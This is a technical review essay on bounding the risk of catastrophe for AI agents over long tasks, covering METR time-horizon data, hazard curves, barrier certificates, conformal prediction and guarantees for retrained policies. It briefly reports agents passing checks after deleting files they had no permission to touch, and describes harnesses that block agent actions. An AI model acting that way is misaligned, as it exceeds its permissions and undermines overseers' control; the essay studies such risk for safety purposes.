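Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* compared METR's 2025 data, from 170 tasks, with a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR had measured these lengths as 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close given the noise. Ord also drew exponential curves over the data for six agents. They fitted about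 as well as METR's curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one free parameter instead of two. Ord judged the fit by eye and asked for a formal comparison.

Human success fell more slowly with task length than it would under a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard their success rate at 12 hours would have been about 6%, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at fixing their earlier mistakes. A mixture of stronger and weaker participants would produce the same pattern.

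Hamilton (2026) made the formal comparison with a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter k controls how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if k = 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. These fits changed Ord's mind, but they did not establish that the Weibull curve fits better overall, because it was the better fit for seven of the 14 language models and METR's logistic curve was the better fit for the other seven.

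The choice of curve matters most at the high success rates that safety requires. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, a constant hazard puts the 99% horizon at 104 seconds, but a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 puts it at about 6 seconds. Ord notes that in the actual fits, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

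A k below 1 does not show that an agent becomes safer as it works, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks gives the same falling curve, as Zhao's proof showed. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation without an accumulating hazard. The Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies chess ratings, predicts the outcome of a contest from the relative strength of the two sides. Here the two sides are the agent and the task, and the task's length measures its strength. An agent might fail a ten-hour task in the first minute simply because the task is hard. This model fits the data about as well as a constant hazard does.

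METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* supports this reading by defining the horizon as a measure of difficulty rather than of how long an agent works. A thousand one-hour maths problems in a row therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. For the risk of an episode, though, the amount of work matters, because an agent that handles a thousand easy requests in a row has a thousand chances to do something irreparable.

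*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, difficulty for the AIs barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. This is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard per human minute, under which an agent that succeeds on 95% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute tasks.

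These curves cannot show whether step 9,000 of an episode is riskier than step 900, because they compare different tasks. Experiments that vary the length of the same job provide more direct evidence, and those of Zhao and of Shen and colleagues both suggest that the hazard rises. Recovery from errors can counteract this rise, but it can prevent a catastrophe only if the agent notices the error before the damage is done. For a language-model agent with a growing history, 2,981 clean short runs are therefore weak evidence about long ones. They are stronger evidence about a drone controller that keeps no memory and meets the same range of conditions throughout its flight.

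### Measurements of longer tasks in 2026

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of the newly released Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

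An analysis published by METR (2026) in March shows that such figures depend strongly on the choice of curve. When the analyst changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The logistic curve had become steeper because it no longer had to fit a few odd failures on easy tasks. The analyst also tested each curve on families of similar tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull curve, the ordinary logistic curve and a flexible local fit predicted about equally well, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best.

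Errors in the human completion times add to the uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the pace of improvement is much less uncertain than the success rate at any given task length.

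By May, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added tasks that should take humans far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

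We can't tell from a model's longer time horizon whether its hazard rises or falls within an episode. In Hamilton's fits, better models had a lower hazard overall, but k, which describes how the hazard changes during an episode, was not clearly related to model size. Models are also weaker on tasks whose success can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them to be useful. If models are similarly weak at judging whether an action is dangerous, a model could have a long horizon on checkable tasks and still be unsafe on open-ended ones.

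### A failed task is not a catastrophe

All these success rates measure how often agents finish a task. An agent that writes a program with a bug has failed, but someone can usually fix the bug or run the agent again. Conversely, an agent can pass the task's automatic check after deleting files it had no permission to touch. In the unsafe cases that Shen and colleagues counted, the agents also completed their tasks.

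A 99% success rate therefore doesn't limit the risk of catastrophe to 1%, and a 50% success rate doesn't imply a high risk. To use the formulas above, engineers must label each trajectory for catastrophe separately from success and count the catastrophes.

Labelling mistakes also distort the estimate of risk. If reviewers miss half of all catastrophes, a clean record that seems to show a risk of at most 1% shows only that it is at most 2%. False alarms make the risk look higher than it is, and a few can make a safe agent fail the test.

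### When the count misleads

The formulas assume independent runs, but repeated attempts at the same task are often not independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose 300 clean runs consist of six attempts at each of 50 tasks. If the task alone decides the outcome, the repeated attempts add no information, and the 95% bound on the risk for a new task is 5.8% instead of 1%. METR accounts for this dependence by resampling families of tasks, then tasks within them, then individual attempts. This is partly why its intervals are so wide.

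The test runs must also resemble the runs in deployment. This is probably the least secure assumption in the calculation, though Prashant and Easwaran call it trivial. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the agents it tested did worse on messier ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, but it is large enough that we shouldn't assume a rate measured in tests will hold in real work.

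Engineers can bound the risk from situations their tests didn't cover if they know how often those situations occur. Suppose they occur in 2% of real episodes, and testing has shown that the risk in the other episodes is at most 1%. In the worst case, every episode with an untested situation ends in catastrophe, so the overall bound is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02, or about 3%. A thousand more tests of familiar situations could lower this bound to just above 2%, but no further.

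The bound holds only for the policy that produced the runs, so further training invalidates it unless engineers can limit how much the policy changes. Selecting a policy by its test results also makes the bound less reliable. If a company tests 20 candidates, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe per episode, the chance that at least one completes 299 clean episodes is 64%. The company can retest the winner on fresh runs, or require 597 clean episodes from every candidate, which keeps the chance that any of them passes by luck below 5%.

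Some failures are too rare to sample. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Limits on catastrophic risk usually need to be much stricter than a 1% failure rate. To show that the risk is at most one in a million per episode, engineers would need about 3 million episodes without a catastrophe, or 30 billion steps if each episode has 10,000. If they can't run that many, they need more information than a count of episodes provides, such as how close each step came to danger or which components must fail together to cause a catastrophe.

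## Combining step-by-step risks into one bound

Engineers often know facts about single steps that they could not learn by counting finished episodes, such as how the agent moves, how strong the noise is and how far away the danger is. Several methods use these facts to bound the risk over the whole episode. They differ in what engineers must know in advance and in how the bound changes as the horizon T grows.

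### Adding or multiplying the risks

The union bound needs only a limit on the hazard after every safe history. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, apply it to language-model agents. A harness is the software between an agent and its tools. The model proposes an action, such as updating a record, and the harness carries out, changes, delays or blocks it. Zhong and Zhu start from a harness that provably keeps the agent inside a safe set forever, as long as these assumptions hold: the model proposes only actions of the expected kinds, the sensors report correctly, and the tools misbehave only in foreseen ways. Let εₜ be an upper bound on the probability that any of these assumptions fails at step t, whatever happened before. The risk over T steps is then at most the sum of the εₜ.

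This bound treats every failed assumption as a catastrophe. In the experiment, models from three families worked through 30 tasks on a simulated service with two servers, only one of which was valid at any moment. In 22 of 450 episodes, the model proposed something outside the expected range, which ended the episode. In the other 428, which took at most 12 tool executions each, the full harness never used the wrong server or made an update twice. That observed rate does not certify anything by itself. The sum of the εₜ can't be smaller than the probability that some assumption fails during an episode. If the true failure rate is near 22 in 450, the bound therefore stays at about 0.05 or above, even if such failures never do any harm.

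The number of failures also barely changed with the length of the task. Seven of 150 episodes failed in this way on tasks with two updates, seven on tasks with four and eight on tasks with six. If the hazard per update were constant, seven failures at two updates would imply about 20 at six. Perhaps the same few tasks fail at any length. If so, a hazard per update taken from the short tasks would overstate the risk of the long ones. Zhong and Zhu warn against copying εₜ from a single experiment. They add that an unforeseen kind of failure has no known probability to include in the sum.

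If the chance of catastrophe in a single step is at most ε everywhere the agent can be, the probability of surviving T steps is at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, March 2026) obtains such an ε from samples of the noise, for systems with known equations of motion. It computes a region inside the safe set such that, from any state in the region, the system stays in the region for one more step with probability at least 1 − ε. One test system has two state variables that must stay inside a disc. With ε = 0.01, the certified probability of staying safe for five steps is 0.9509, with 99.9% confidence that the noise samples were not misleading. The same ε guarantees a probability of only 0.37 over 100 steps and almost zero over 1,000. Certifying 0.95 over 1,000 steps would require an ε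 of about 0.00005 and nearly 200 times as many samples.

Multiplying is valid only under two conditions, which are easy to miss. First, the system must stay in the computed region, not just in the safe set, because the bound on the next hazard holds only inside that region. Second, the 99.9% confidence must cover all states in the region at once. Other results by Wu and colleagues give this confidence for any one state chosen in advance, but they point out that these results don't extend to several steps. Noise determines which states the system visits, and the samples could be misleading about exactly those states.

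The same disc also contains a robust invariant set, which no disturbance in the permitted range can push the system out of. It covers 45% of the disc, compared with 65% for the region with ε = 0.01. The five-step guarantee is therefore useful only for starting points outside the invariant set.

### Scoring how close the agent is to danger

Adding and multiplying with a single ε treats a state at the edge of a cliff like a state a kilometre away. A barrier certificate replaces ε with a danger score for every state. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average, from any safe state. If it starts at v, then

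risk over T steps ≤ v + cT.

To prove this, we freeze the score at the moment of catastrophe. The expected score starts at v and rises by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most v + cT. The final score is at least 1 in every run with a catastrophe and at least 0 in every other run, so its expected value is at least the probability of catastrophe. That probability is therefore at most v + cT.

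The union bound is the crudest case, in which every safe state has a score of 0 and catastrophe has a score of 1. Then v is 0 and c is the largest hazard in any state.

A better score can do much more. Suppose a robot walks near a cliff. At each step it moves one metre away from the edge with probability 0.6 and one metre towards it with probability 0.4, and it falls at distance 0. The hazard is 0.4 at a distance of one metre and zero everywhere else. An engineer who uses only that worst hazard gets a vacuous union bound from the third step on. Now take the score (2/3)ᵈ at distance d. Its expected value after one step is

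0.6 × (2/3)ᵈ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ᵈ⁻¹ = (2/3)ᵈ,

so c = 0. A robot that starts ten metres from the edge therefore has a risk of at most (2/3)¹⁰, or 0.017, over any number of steps. With c = 0, the horizon has disappeared from the bound.

The bound grows with time if a wall stops the robot from getting further than 20 metres from the cliff. The robot stays put when it tries to pass the wall, so the expected score there rises by about 0.00006 per step. The bound becomes 0.017 + 0.00006 × T, which is 0.08 after 1,000 steps and 0.62 after 10,000. The true risks are about 0.04 and 0.20. The bound is loose, but some growth is unavoidable because the wall keeps the robot close enough to the cliff for a long run of bad luck to carry it over.

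Under a hazard floor, no score with c = 0 is useful. Suppose the hazard is at least ε in every safe state, and let m be the lowest score of any safe state. If m were below 1, the expected score one step after the lowest state would be at least ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × m, which is more than m. With c = 0 the expected score may not rise, so every state must have a score of at least 1, and the certificate shows only that the risk is at most 1. If c may be positive, the same calculation shows that v + cT is at least εT until it reaches 1, so no score of this kind can give a tighter bound than the sum of the floors.

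If the score can also depend on the number of steps left, c can be 0 in any system. For example, the score can be the exact probability of catastrophe in the remaining steps. Its starting value v is then the risk of the whole episode, so the bound still depends on the horizon, but through v instead of the term containing c.

Uncertainty about the noise can also shorten the useful horizon. For the disc, Wu and colleagues computed a score with c = 0.0007 when they assumed the noise distribution was known, so the bound is vacuous within about 1,400 steps. When they estimated the distribution from samples, c was 0.0107, including a safety allowance of 0.01 for sampling error. They prove the sampled version only for a single step. Even if it held for longer runs, it would be vacuous within 94 steps. Making the allowance ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples.

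*Making Task Abstractions Executable* (Kim, Back and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much such a bound can understate a system's reliability. A simulated robot has to pass three points in order, such as a switch, a door and a goal, in three stages of two seconds each. Its danger score is a weighted square of its distance from the planned path, and noise raises the expected score by at most a fixed amount per step. From this, Kim and colleagues compute a tube around the path wide enough to contain the robot for the whole task with a chosen probability. They could certify a success probability of only 50%, although the robot succeeded in all 300 test runs. At 80%, 90% or 95%, the certificate failed however they changed the layout. This is partly because the proof ignores how much the controller reduces the error at each step and counts only what the noise adds, so the bound keeps growing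 with T.

### Certificates for reaching a goal

Many tasks end when the agent arrives somewhere, and then the agent need not be safe forever. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, certify that an agent reaches a target without first entering an unsafe region. They call their danger score a reach-avoid supermartingale, after the term in probability theory for a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one. For a required success probability p, the score V must meet four conditions:

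- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Until the agent reaches the target, V falls by at least some fixed amount ε per step on average, wherever it is no higher than 1/(1 − p).

Multiplying V by 1 − p gives a danger score of the earlier kind, with v at most 1 − p and c = 0, so the risk is at most 1 − p over any horizon. The fourth condition also guarantees progress. V starts at 1 or less, can't go below 0 and loses ε per step on average, so the agent takes at most 1/ε steps on average to either arrive or reach the danger threshold.

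Žikelić and colleagues train the policy and the score together as two neural networks. A verifier checks the conditions on a grid of states, with a margin to cover the states in between, and returns every violation for further training. With no time limit on the episode, the method certified a success probability of 93.3% for a simple system in the plane, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for steering past two obstacles. On the same tasks, a score trained only to prove arrival gave 83.4%, 47.9% and no certificate. Even the better figures leave a possible failure rate of 7% to 10% per episode. The guarantee also ends at the target, so an agent that has to keep working near danger after it arrives needs a separate guarantee for that period.

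*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, a later paper by Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, gets a tighter bound from the same scores. If danger begins at a score of λ, the old bound on the risk is 1/λ. Suppose the expected score after each step is at most γ times the current score, where γ is below 1 (here a rate of decline, not a discount factor), and the score takes at least N steps to climb from 1 to λ. The new bound is then γᴺ/λ.

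The proof first divides the score after t steps by γᵗ. The expected value of this adjusted score still never rises, but a run that reaches danger after N or more steps ends with at least λ/γᴺ instead of λ. The argument for barrier certificates then gives the result. N is (λ − 1)/(L × Δ), rounded down, where Δ is the farthest the system can move in one step and L is the steepest slope of the score. Gaussian noise puts no limit on how far the system can move in one step, so the bound does not improve for systems with such noise.

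In the paper's illustration, γ is 0.99, the slope L is 5 and Δ is 0.1. At λ = 100, the bound on the risk falls from 1% to about 0.14%. These numbers are meant to represent a test environment called Nine Rooms, but λ cannot reach 100 there with a slope of 5. Nine Rooms is a square with sides of length 3, and no two points in it are more than 6 apart by the paper's distance measure, so the score can rise from 1 to at most 31. A steeper score could reach 100, but N cannot exceed the number of steps needed to reach the danger, which is at most 60. At γ = 0.99, the improvement would then cut the bound by less than half.

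In Nine Rooms, the agent has to get from one corner room to the opposite one without touching a wall. The method failed to certify any policy for the whole trip, so Žikelić and colleagues split it into three parts, certified success rates of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, and multiplied these to get 33.0%. None of the runs they plotted touched a wall, so the real success rate is probably much higher. As with the replanning robot, the bound weakens with the number of parts instead of the length of the horizon, and ten parts certified at 75% each would give a bound below 6%.

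### Treating a whole run as one data point

Conformal prediction uses recorded runs and a model that predicts them, and it doesn't require equations of motion or a limit on the hazard. Suppose engineers have measured the model's prediction error in n calibration runs and will tolerate a failure probability α. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a threshold. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. If nothing unsafe lies within the threshold of the predicted path, the run is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

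The rank can't be higher than n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. An episode of 1,000 steps has an error to bound at every step. To keep the total failure probability at 5%, the union bound allows 0.005% per step, and the engineers need 19,999 calibration runs. If they instead score each run by its worst step, each run supplies a single number and 19 runs are enough.

The single band has to fit the worst step of the episode, so it may be much too wide at the start, where predictions are usually good. Weighting the steps differently helps, but engineers have to choose the weights using separate runs. The band also gets wider with the horizon, because the worst of 1,000 errors tends to be larger than the worst of ten. It covers only as many steps as the calibration runs had. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineers might have recorded. There is up to a 38% chance that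 they recorded a set for which the true failure probability is above 5%, and up to a 14% chance that it is above 10%. To be 95% confident that it is at most 5%, they need 59 runs, which is also the number of failure-free episodes that would give the same confidence.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, February 2026) applies both versions, using 1,000 calibration runs with α = 0.1. It then takes 2,000 new starting states and counts those for which the whole band avoids danger. On CartPole, the policy trained with this method kept a high certified probability of staying safe for at least 50 steps, while policies from five other methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps.

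The certified probability can't exceed 0.83, even if all 2,000 starting states pass, because the formula subtracts 0.03 for sampling error and multiplies the rest by 0.9 and by 0.95. If none of the 1,000 calibration runs had contained a violation, counting them would have shown with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 0.3%. Engineers can still check the band against a new obstacle without new runs, or use it to find out which starting states are safe.

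The factor of 0.9 also depends on the strong assumption that the band holds with probability 0.9 from every starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction ensures this only on average over starting states. The cautious calculation therefore subtracts α instead of multiplying by 1 − α. If half of the starting states pass, subtracting gives 0.40 before the other corrections, while the paper's formula gives 0.45.

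In most of these experiments, scoring whole runs did no better than splitting the allowed error probability across steps, and on a two-dimensional drone it did worse. Ma and colleagues attribute the similar results to prediction errors staying about the same size throughout a run. The number of runs probably matters too. With 1,000 runs of 50 steps, the split version can use the second-largest prediction error at each step as its threshold. With the same number of runs but more than 100 steps, it would have no finite threshold, while the whole-run version would still work.

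### Checking a long-term probability at every step

A certificate for a fixed policy is little help when the policy is still learning or is too complicated to analyse. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, instead guarantee safety by checking each action. They first compute, for every state, the probability F that the system stays safe over a long period. During the run, the controller checks only an action's immediate effect on F. In the simplest version, the expected rate of change of F must be at least −a × (F − (1 − ε)), where a is a positive constant and 1 − ε is the required level of safety. F may therefore fall quickly when it is well above 1 − ε, may fall only slowly when it is near that level, and must rise when it is below. Wang and colleagues prove that the average of F over all runs then never drops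 below 1 − ε. For a large class of systems, the condition is linear in the action, so a controller can check it in real time.

The theorem assumes that some action always satisfies the condition. After an irreversible catastrophe, F is 0 and no action can raise it, so the assumption fails in the runs where a catastrophe happens. Let F be the probability that a given backup policy survives all the remaining steps. A stricter rule avoids the problem by allowing only actions that don't lower the expected value of F. Under this rule, 1 − F is a danger score with c = 0, and the risk of the episode is at most the backup policy's risk at the start. The backup policy's own action always satisfies the rule, so the agent always has a permitted action. Wang and Gros's rule for replanning with γ fixed at 1 works the same way.

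Engineers can also give the agent an allowance, D, for the sum of the expected drops in F over the episode. The risk is then at most the backup policy's risk plus D. For the robot by the cliff, without the wall, the backup policy is still to walk away, which has a risk of 0.017 from ten metres. If the engineers accept a total risk of 0.05, the allowance is 0.033. Suppose the robot's work requires steps that go either way with equal probability. Such a step lowers F by an average of about 0.0014 at ten metres from the edge and 0.000025 at 20 metres, so the allowance permits about 22 of these steps at ten metres or 1,300 at 20 metres. The robot survives with probability at least 0.95 over any horizon, though it never looks more than one step ahead.

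The hard part is now calculating F. Wang and colleagues estimate it either by simulation, reweighting runs of one controller to evaluate another, or by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the period. When F is close to 1, simulation takes as much work as any other measurement of rare failures. The theorem also assumes the exact F, so if the computed value is too high, the guarantee is too.

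### Choosing a method

| Method | What engineers need | Effect of a longer horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of hazards | A limit ε on the hazard after every safe history | Risk bound is εT |
| Product | The same | Risk bound is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ |
| Danger score, c above 0 | A model of the dynamics and noise | Risk bound is v + cT |
| Danger score, c = 0 | The same, and a system that can drift to safety or finish | None |
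| Conformal, error split by step | At least T/α − 1 recorded runs | More runs |
| Conformal, worst step of each run | At least 1/α − 1 recorded runs | A wider band |
| Check on long-term survival | F for a backup policy | F is lower at the start, unless the backup policy reaches safety |

If the hazards are accurate, their sum is a good enough bound whenever it is 0.1 or less, because the true risk is then at most 5% lower than the bound. If the sum is large only because ε comes from the most dangerous state, a danger score is worth the work. Engineers should first try to get c = 0 by checking whether the task has an end or the agent can reach a robust invariant set. If neither is true, they should expect the bound to grow with T and compare it with simulated runs before rejecting a system, since Kim and colleagues' robot never failed despite its 50% certificate.

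Without a model of the dynamics, counting clean episodes is simpler than conformal prediction and usually gives a stronger result for one fixed policy and one fixed definition of catastrophe. Conformal prediction is better when the obstacles or starting states will change. If nobody can analyse a policy, the check on long-term survival needs only a good backup policy, which can be much simpler than the policy it protects. Engineers should focus on measuring the backup policy, because the agent's guarantee can't be better than the backup's.

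## Carrying a guarantee over to a changed policy or an attacked agent

Each guarantee so far covers only one policy, so retraining the agent invalidates it, and testing the new policy may take millions of episodes. A transferred guarantee avoids those tests by taking the measured risk of a base policy and adding a proved limit on how much the change can raise it. The same mathematics applies to an agent that learns by copying an expert and to one whose sensors an attacker has tampered with, because both act almost like an agent whose risk is known.

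### Why small changes multiply

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, for each step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the environment then moves to the next state. If only the policy changes, the other factors stay the same, so the new probability of a trajectory divided by the old one is the product, over all steps, of the new probability of the chosen action divided by its old probability.

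Cloete and colleagues require this ratio to be at most α for every action in every state. (α can't be below 1, because a policy can't make all actions less likely at once.) After T steps, no trajectory is more than α^T times as likely as before. Adding up the trajectories that contain a catastrophe gives

new risk ≤ base risk × α^T.

The proof requires no model of the environment and no list of dangerous states. It also holds in a changed environment, as long as no transition becomes more than α times as likely. A steady wind that shifts the mean of some Gaussian noise even slightly violates this condition for every finite α, because the ratio of new to old likelihoods grows without limit in the tail.

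Gaussian policies have the same problem, so Cloete and colleagues enforce the limit with software. Before each action, the software replaces the new policy's proposed distribution with the closest one that respects α. The replacement must have a smaller standard deviation than the base policy, so the base policy has to be fairly random to leave any room for change. When the action is a single number, α = 1.25 lets the average action move by about a fifth of the base policy's standard deviation.

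### A robot with 21 steps

In the experiment, a simulated robot failed if it entered a hazard or did not reach a goal within a time limit. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave an upper bound of 0.009 on its probability of failure. With T = 21, the transferred bound is 0.009 × α²¹, which reaches 1 at an α of about 1.25. Cloete and colleagues also tested the changed policies directly, with 1,000 episodes for each value of α. The bounds from these tests stayed near 0.025 for α between 1 and 1.25.

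Even 0.025 probably overstates the risk. At α = 1 the robot follows the base policy, and ten times as many runs of that policy had given a bound of 0.009. With 1,000 episodes, the bound at the confidence level used for the base policy would have been 0.016 even if none had failed.

The guarantee also allowed very little improvement. At α = 1.12, where the transferred bound is already 0.1, successful episodes were only 2% shorter than under the base policy. For a policy trained with the limit in place, the reduction grew until α was around 10 and then levelled off at about 14%. At α = 10 the formula gives a 19-digit number, which is useless as a bound on a probability, but the bound from test runs was only about 0.025 even at α = 100. A policy that trained without regard to the hazard, and that the software restricted only afterwards, did much worse at α = 100, and its average path ran straight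 through the hazard.

For an episode of 1,000 steps with the same base risk, the transferred bound would reach 1 at an α of about 1.005. At that α, the average action could move by only half a percent of a standard deviation.

### Where the looseness comes from

Cloete and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call "artificial probability mass". The base policy's action probabilities add up to 1 in each state. Multiplied by 1.25, they add up to 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is not the probability of anything. This surplus compounds at every step, so after 21 steps the total is 108. Cloete and colleagues conclude that the bound is tight only in the trivial case α = 1.

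That conclusion is too strong, because some environments attain the bound exactly. Suppose a machine fails only if the agent presses the same button at all 21 steps. A base policy that presses it with probability 0.8 at each step makes the machine fail with probability 0.8²¹, or about 0.009. A new policy that always presses it has a ratio of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and makes the machine fail every time. The base risk, α and T alone are therefore not enough to prove a better bound.

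Most catastrophes don't take 21 deliberate steps, and engineers who know more about the danger can prove a much tighter bound. If the base policy's hazard is at most h in every safe state, a ratio limit of α keeps the new policy's hazard at or below αh in each of them. By the union bound, the new policy's risk over T steps is then at most αhT. With h = 0.00001, T = 1,000 and α = 1.25, that is 0.0125, while the bound based on α^T is vacuous. But the limit h must also hold in states that the base policy rarely visits. Counting clean episodes can't establish this, since a robot may have a clean record only because it seldom goes near the edge.

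Cloete and colleagues instead made T smaller. They had trained the base policy with a limit of 100 steps, but by the end of training it needed only about 14 on average, so they cut the limit to 21 and measured the base risk again. They also let the robot choose an action only a tenth as often as the simulator's default. The bound would have reached 1 at α = 1.05 with the original time limit, and at α = 1.02 with the default control rate, which would have turned the 21 steps into 210. A robot that decides less often also reacts more slowly, but the measured base risk reflects this because the base runs use the same coarse steps.

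The theorem also allows a different α at each step, and only their product matters. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the new policy could use a ratio of 1.25 at 21 steps and copy the base policy at the other 979. This suits a task such as a long flight with a short landing, where a new policy is useful only at the end.

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) argues that the α^T bound becomes vacuous over long horizons, and limits the neural network's weights instead. Engineers first label every state-action pair that could lead directly to an unsafe state. An algorithm then computes a range for each weight such that any network within these ranges prefers a safe action in every state that has an unsafe one. After each training update, the software clips the weights back into their ranges. The agent never takes an unsafe action, so its hazard is zero and episode length doesn't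 matter.

This certificate requires much more knowledge than SPoRt gets from its 10,000 runs, and the agent must always take its preferred action instead of choosing at random. It also covers only the original task, not the new one the agent is learning. It can't work under a hazard floor, because in some state every action could lead to catastrophe, so none can be labeled "safe". Anisimov and colleagues tested it on small grid worlds, where a complete list of labels is feasible.

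### Limiting the change over the whole trajectory

The bound no longer depends on the episode's length if the limit applies to the whole trajectory. Software can multiply the actual ratios as an episode unfolds and allow only actions that keep the running product at or below, say, 10. Once the product reaches that limit, the agent returns to the base policy. No trajectory is then more than ten times as likely as under the base policy, so a base risk of 0.009 becomes at most 0.09 over any number of steps.

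The running product also falls whenever the agent takes an action that the new policy made less likely. Suppose the base policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses them with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375. The highest ratio of new to base probability is 1.25, so the α^T rule would reach a factor of 10 in about ten steps, while the running product takes about 70 steps on average.

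Another way to limit the change is by the squared Hellinger distance, D², between the two distributions of trajectories. For each trajectory, one takes the square roots of its old and new probabilities, subtracts one from the other and squares the result. D² is the sum over all trajectories. It is 0 if the policies behave identically and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. For any definition of catastrophe,

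√(new risk) ≤ √(base risk) + D,

which implies that the new risk is at most 2 × base risk + 2D². Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, print this last inequality with D² in place of 2D². That version fails even for a single step. If the base risk is 0.01 and the new risk is 0.09, D² is 0.042, and their formula gives a bound of 0.062. The slip affects only the constant, and there is still no T in the corrected version.

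Limiting D² at each step makes the bound depend on T again, but it grows far more slowly than α^T. If the squared distance between the two policies' action probabilities is at most d² in every state, D² for the episode is at most T × d². The following bounds assume a base risk of 0.009 at every horizon. The second row uses the per-step distance for a policy that changes action probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.5025 and 0.4975, for which α is 1.005.

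| Limit on the change | Risk bound, 21 steps | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 1.005 at each step | 0.010 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared distance of 0.00000625 at each step | 0.011 | 0.030 | 0.78 |
| Ratio of 10 for the whole trajectory | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Squared distance of 0.01 for the whole trajectory | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The second row is better than the first because it uses more information. A ratio limit of 1.005 also permits a policy that never takes an action the base policy took once in 200 steps, which can be fatal if that action kept the machine cool.

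A distance limit doesn't work well for very small risks. With a base risk of one in a million and D² = 0.01, the new risk could still be about 0.01, because the changed policy might differ from the base policy almost entirely by causing more catastrophes. Limiting the whole-trajectory ratio to 10 would keep the risk at or below one in 100,000. A ratio limit is therefore the better choice when the base policy is extremely safe, though a distance limit can often be more useful when the base risk is around 1%.

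### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, an agent watches an expert, such as a human driver, and learns to choose the same actions. The expert is the base policy, and the learner's small mistakes are the change to that policy. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded step as a separate example of a state and the correct action.

A walk along a cliff shows why the mistakes can add up so quickly. The learner copies each step correctly with probability 0.999. One wrong step takes it over the edge, where no demonstration has been and where it stays until the episode ends. The expected number of steps off the path is about 4.9 in a 100-step episode and 18.8 in a 200-step episode. Doubling the length almost quadruples this number, because the learner has twice as many chances to fall and an average fall keeps it off the path for twice as many steps.

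The older theory gives the same growth. In the version Foster and colleagues review, the learner's extra cost is at most roughly R × T × ε, where ε is its error rate on the states the expert visits and R is the largest possible cost of an episode. If every step can have a cost of 1, then R = T and the bound grows with the square of T. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell used a three-state example to show that this bound can't be improved in general.

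A catastrophe can happen only once per episode, so R = 1 and the bound is proportional to T rather than T². In the cliff example, doubling the horizon raises the probability of a fall from 0.095 to 0.18.

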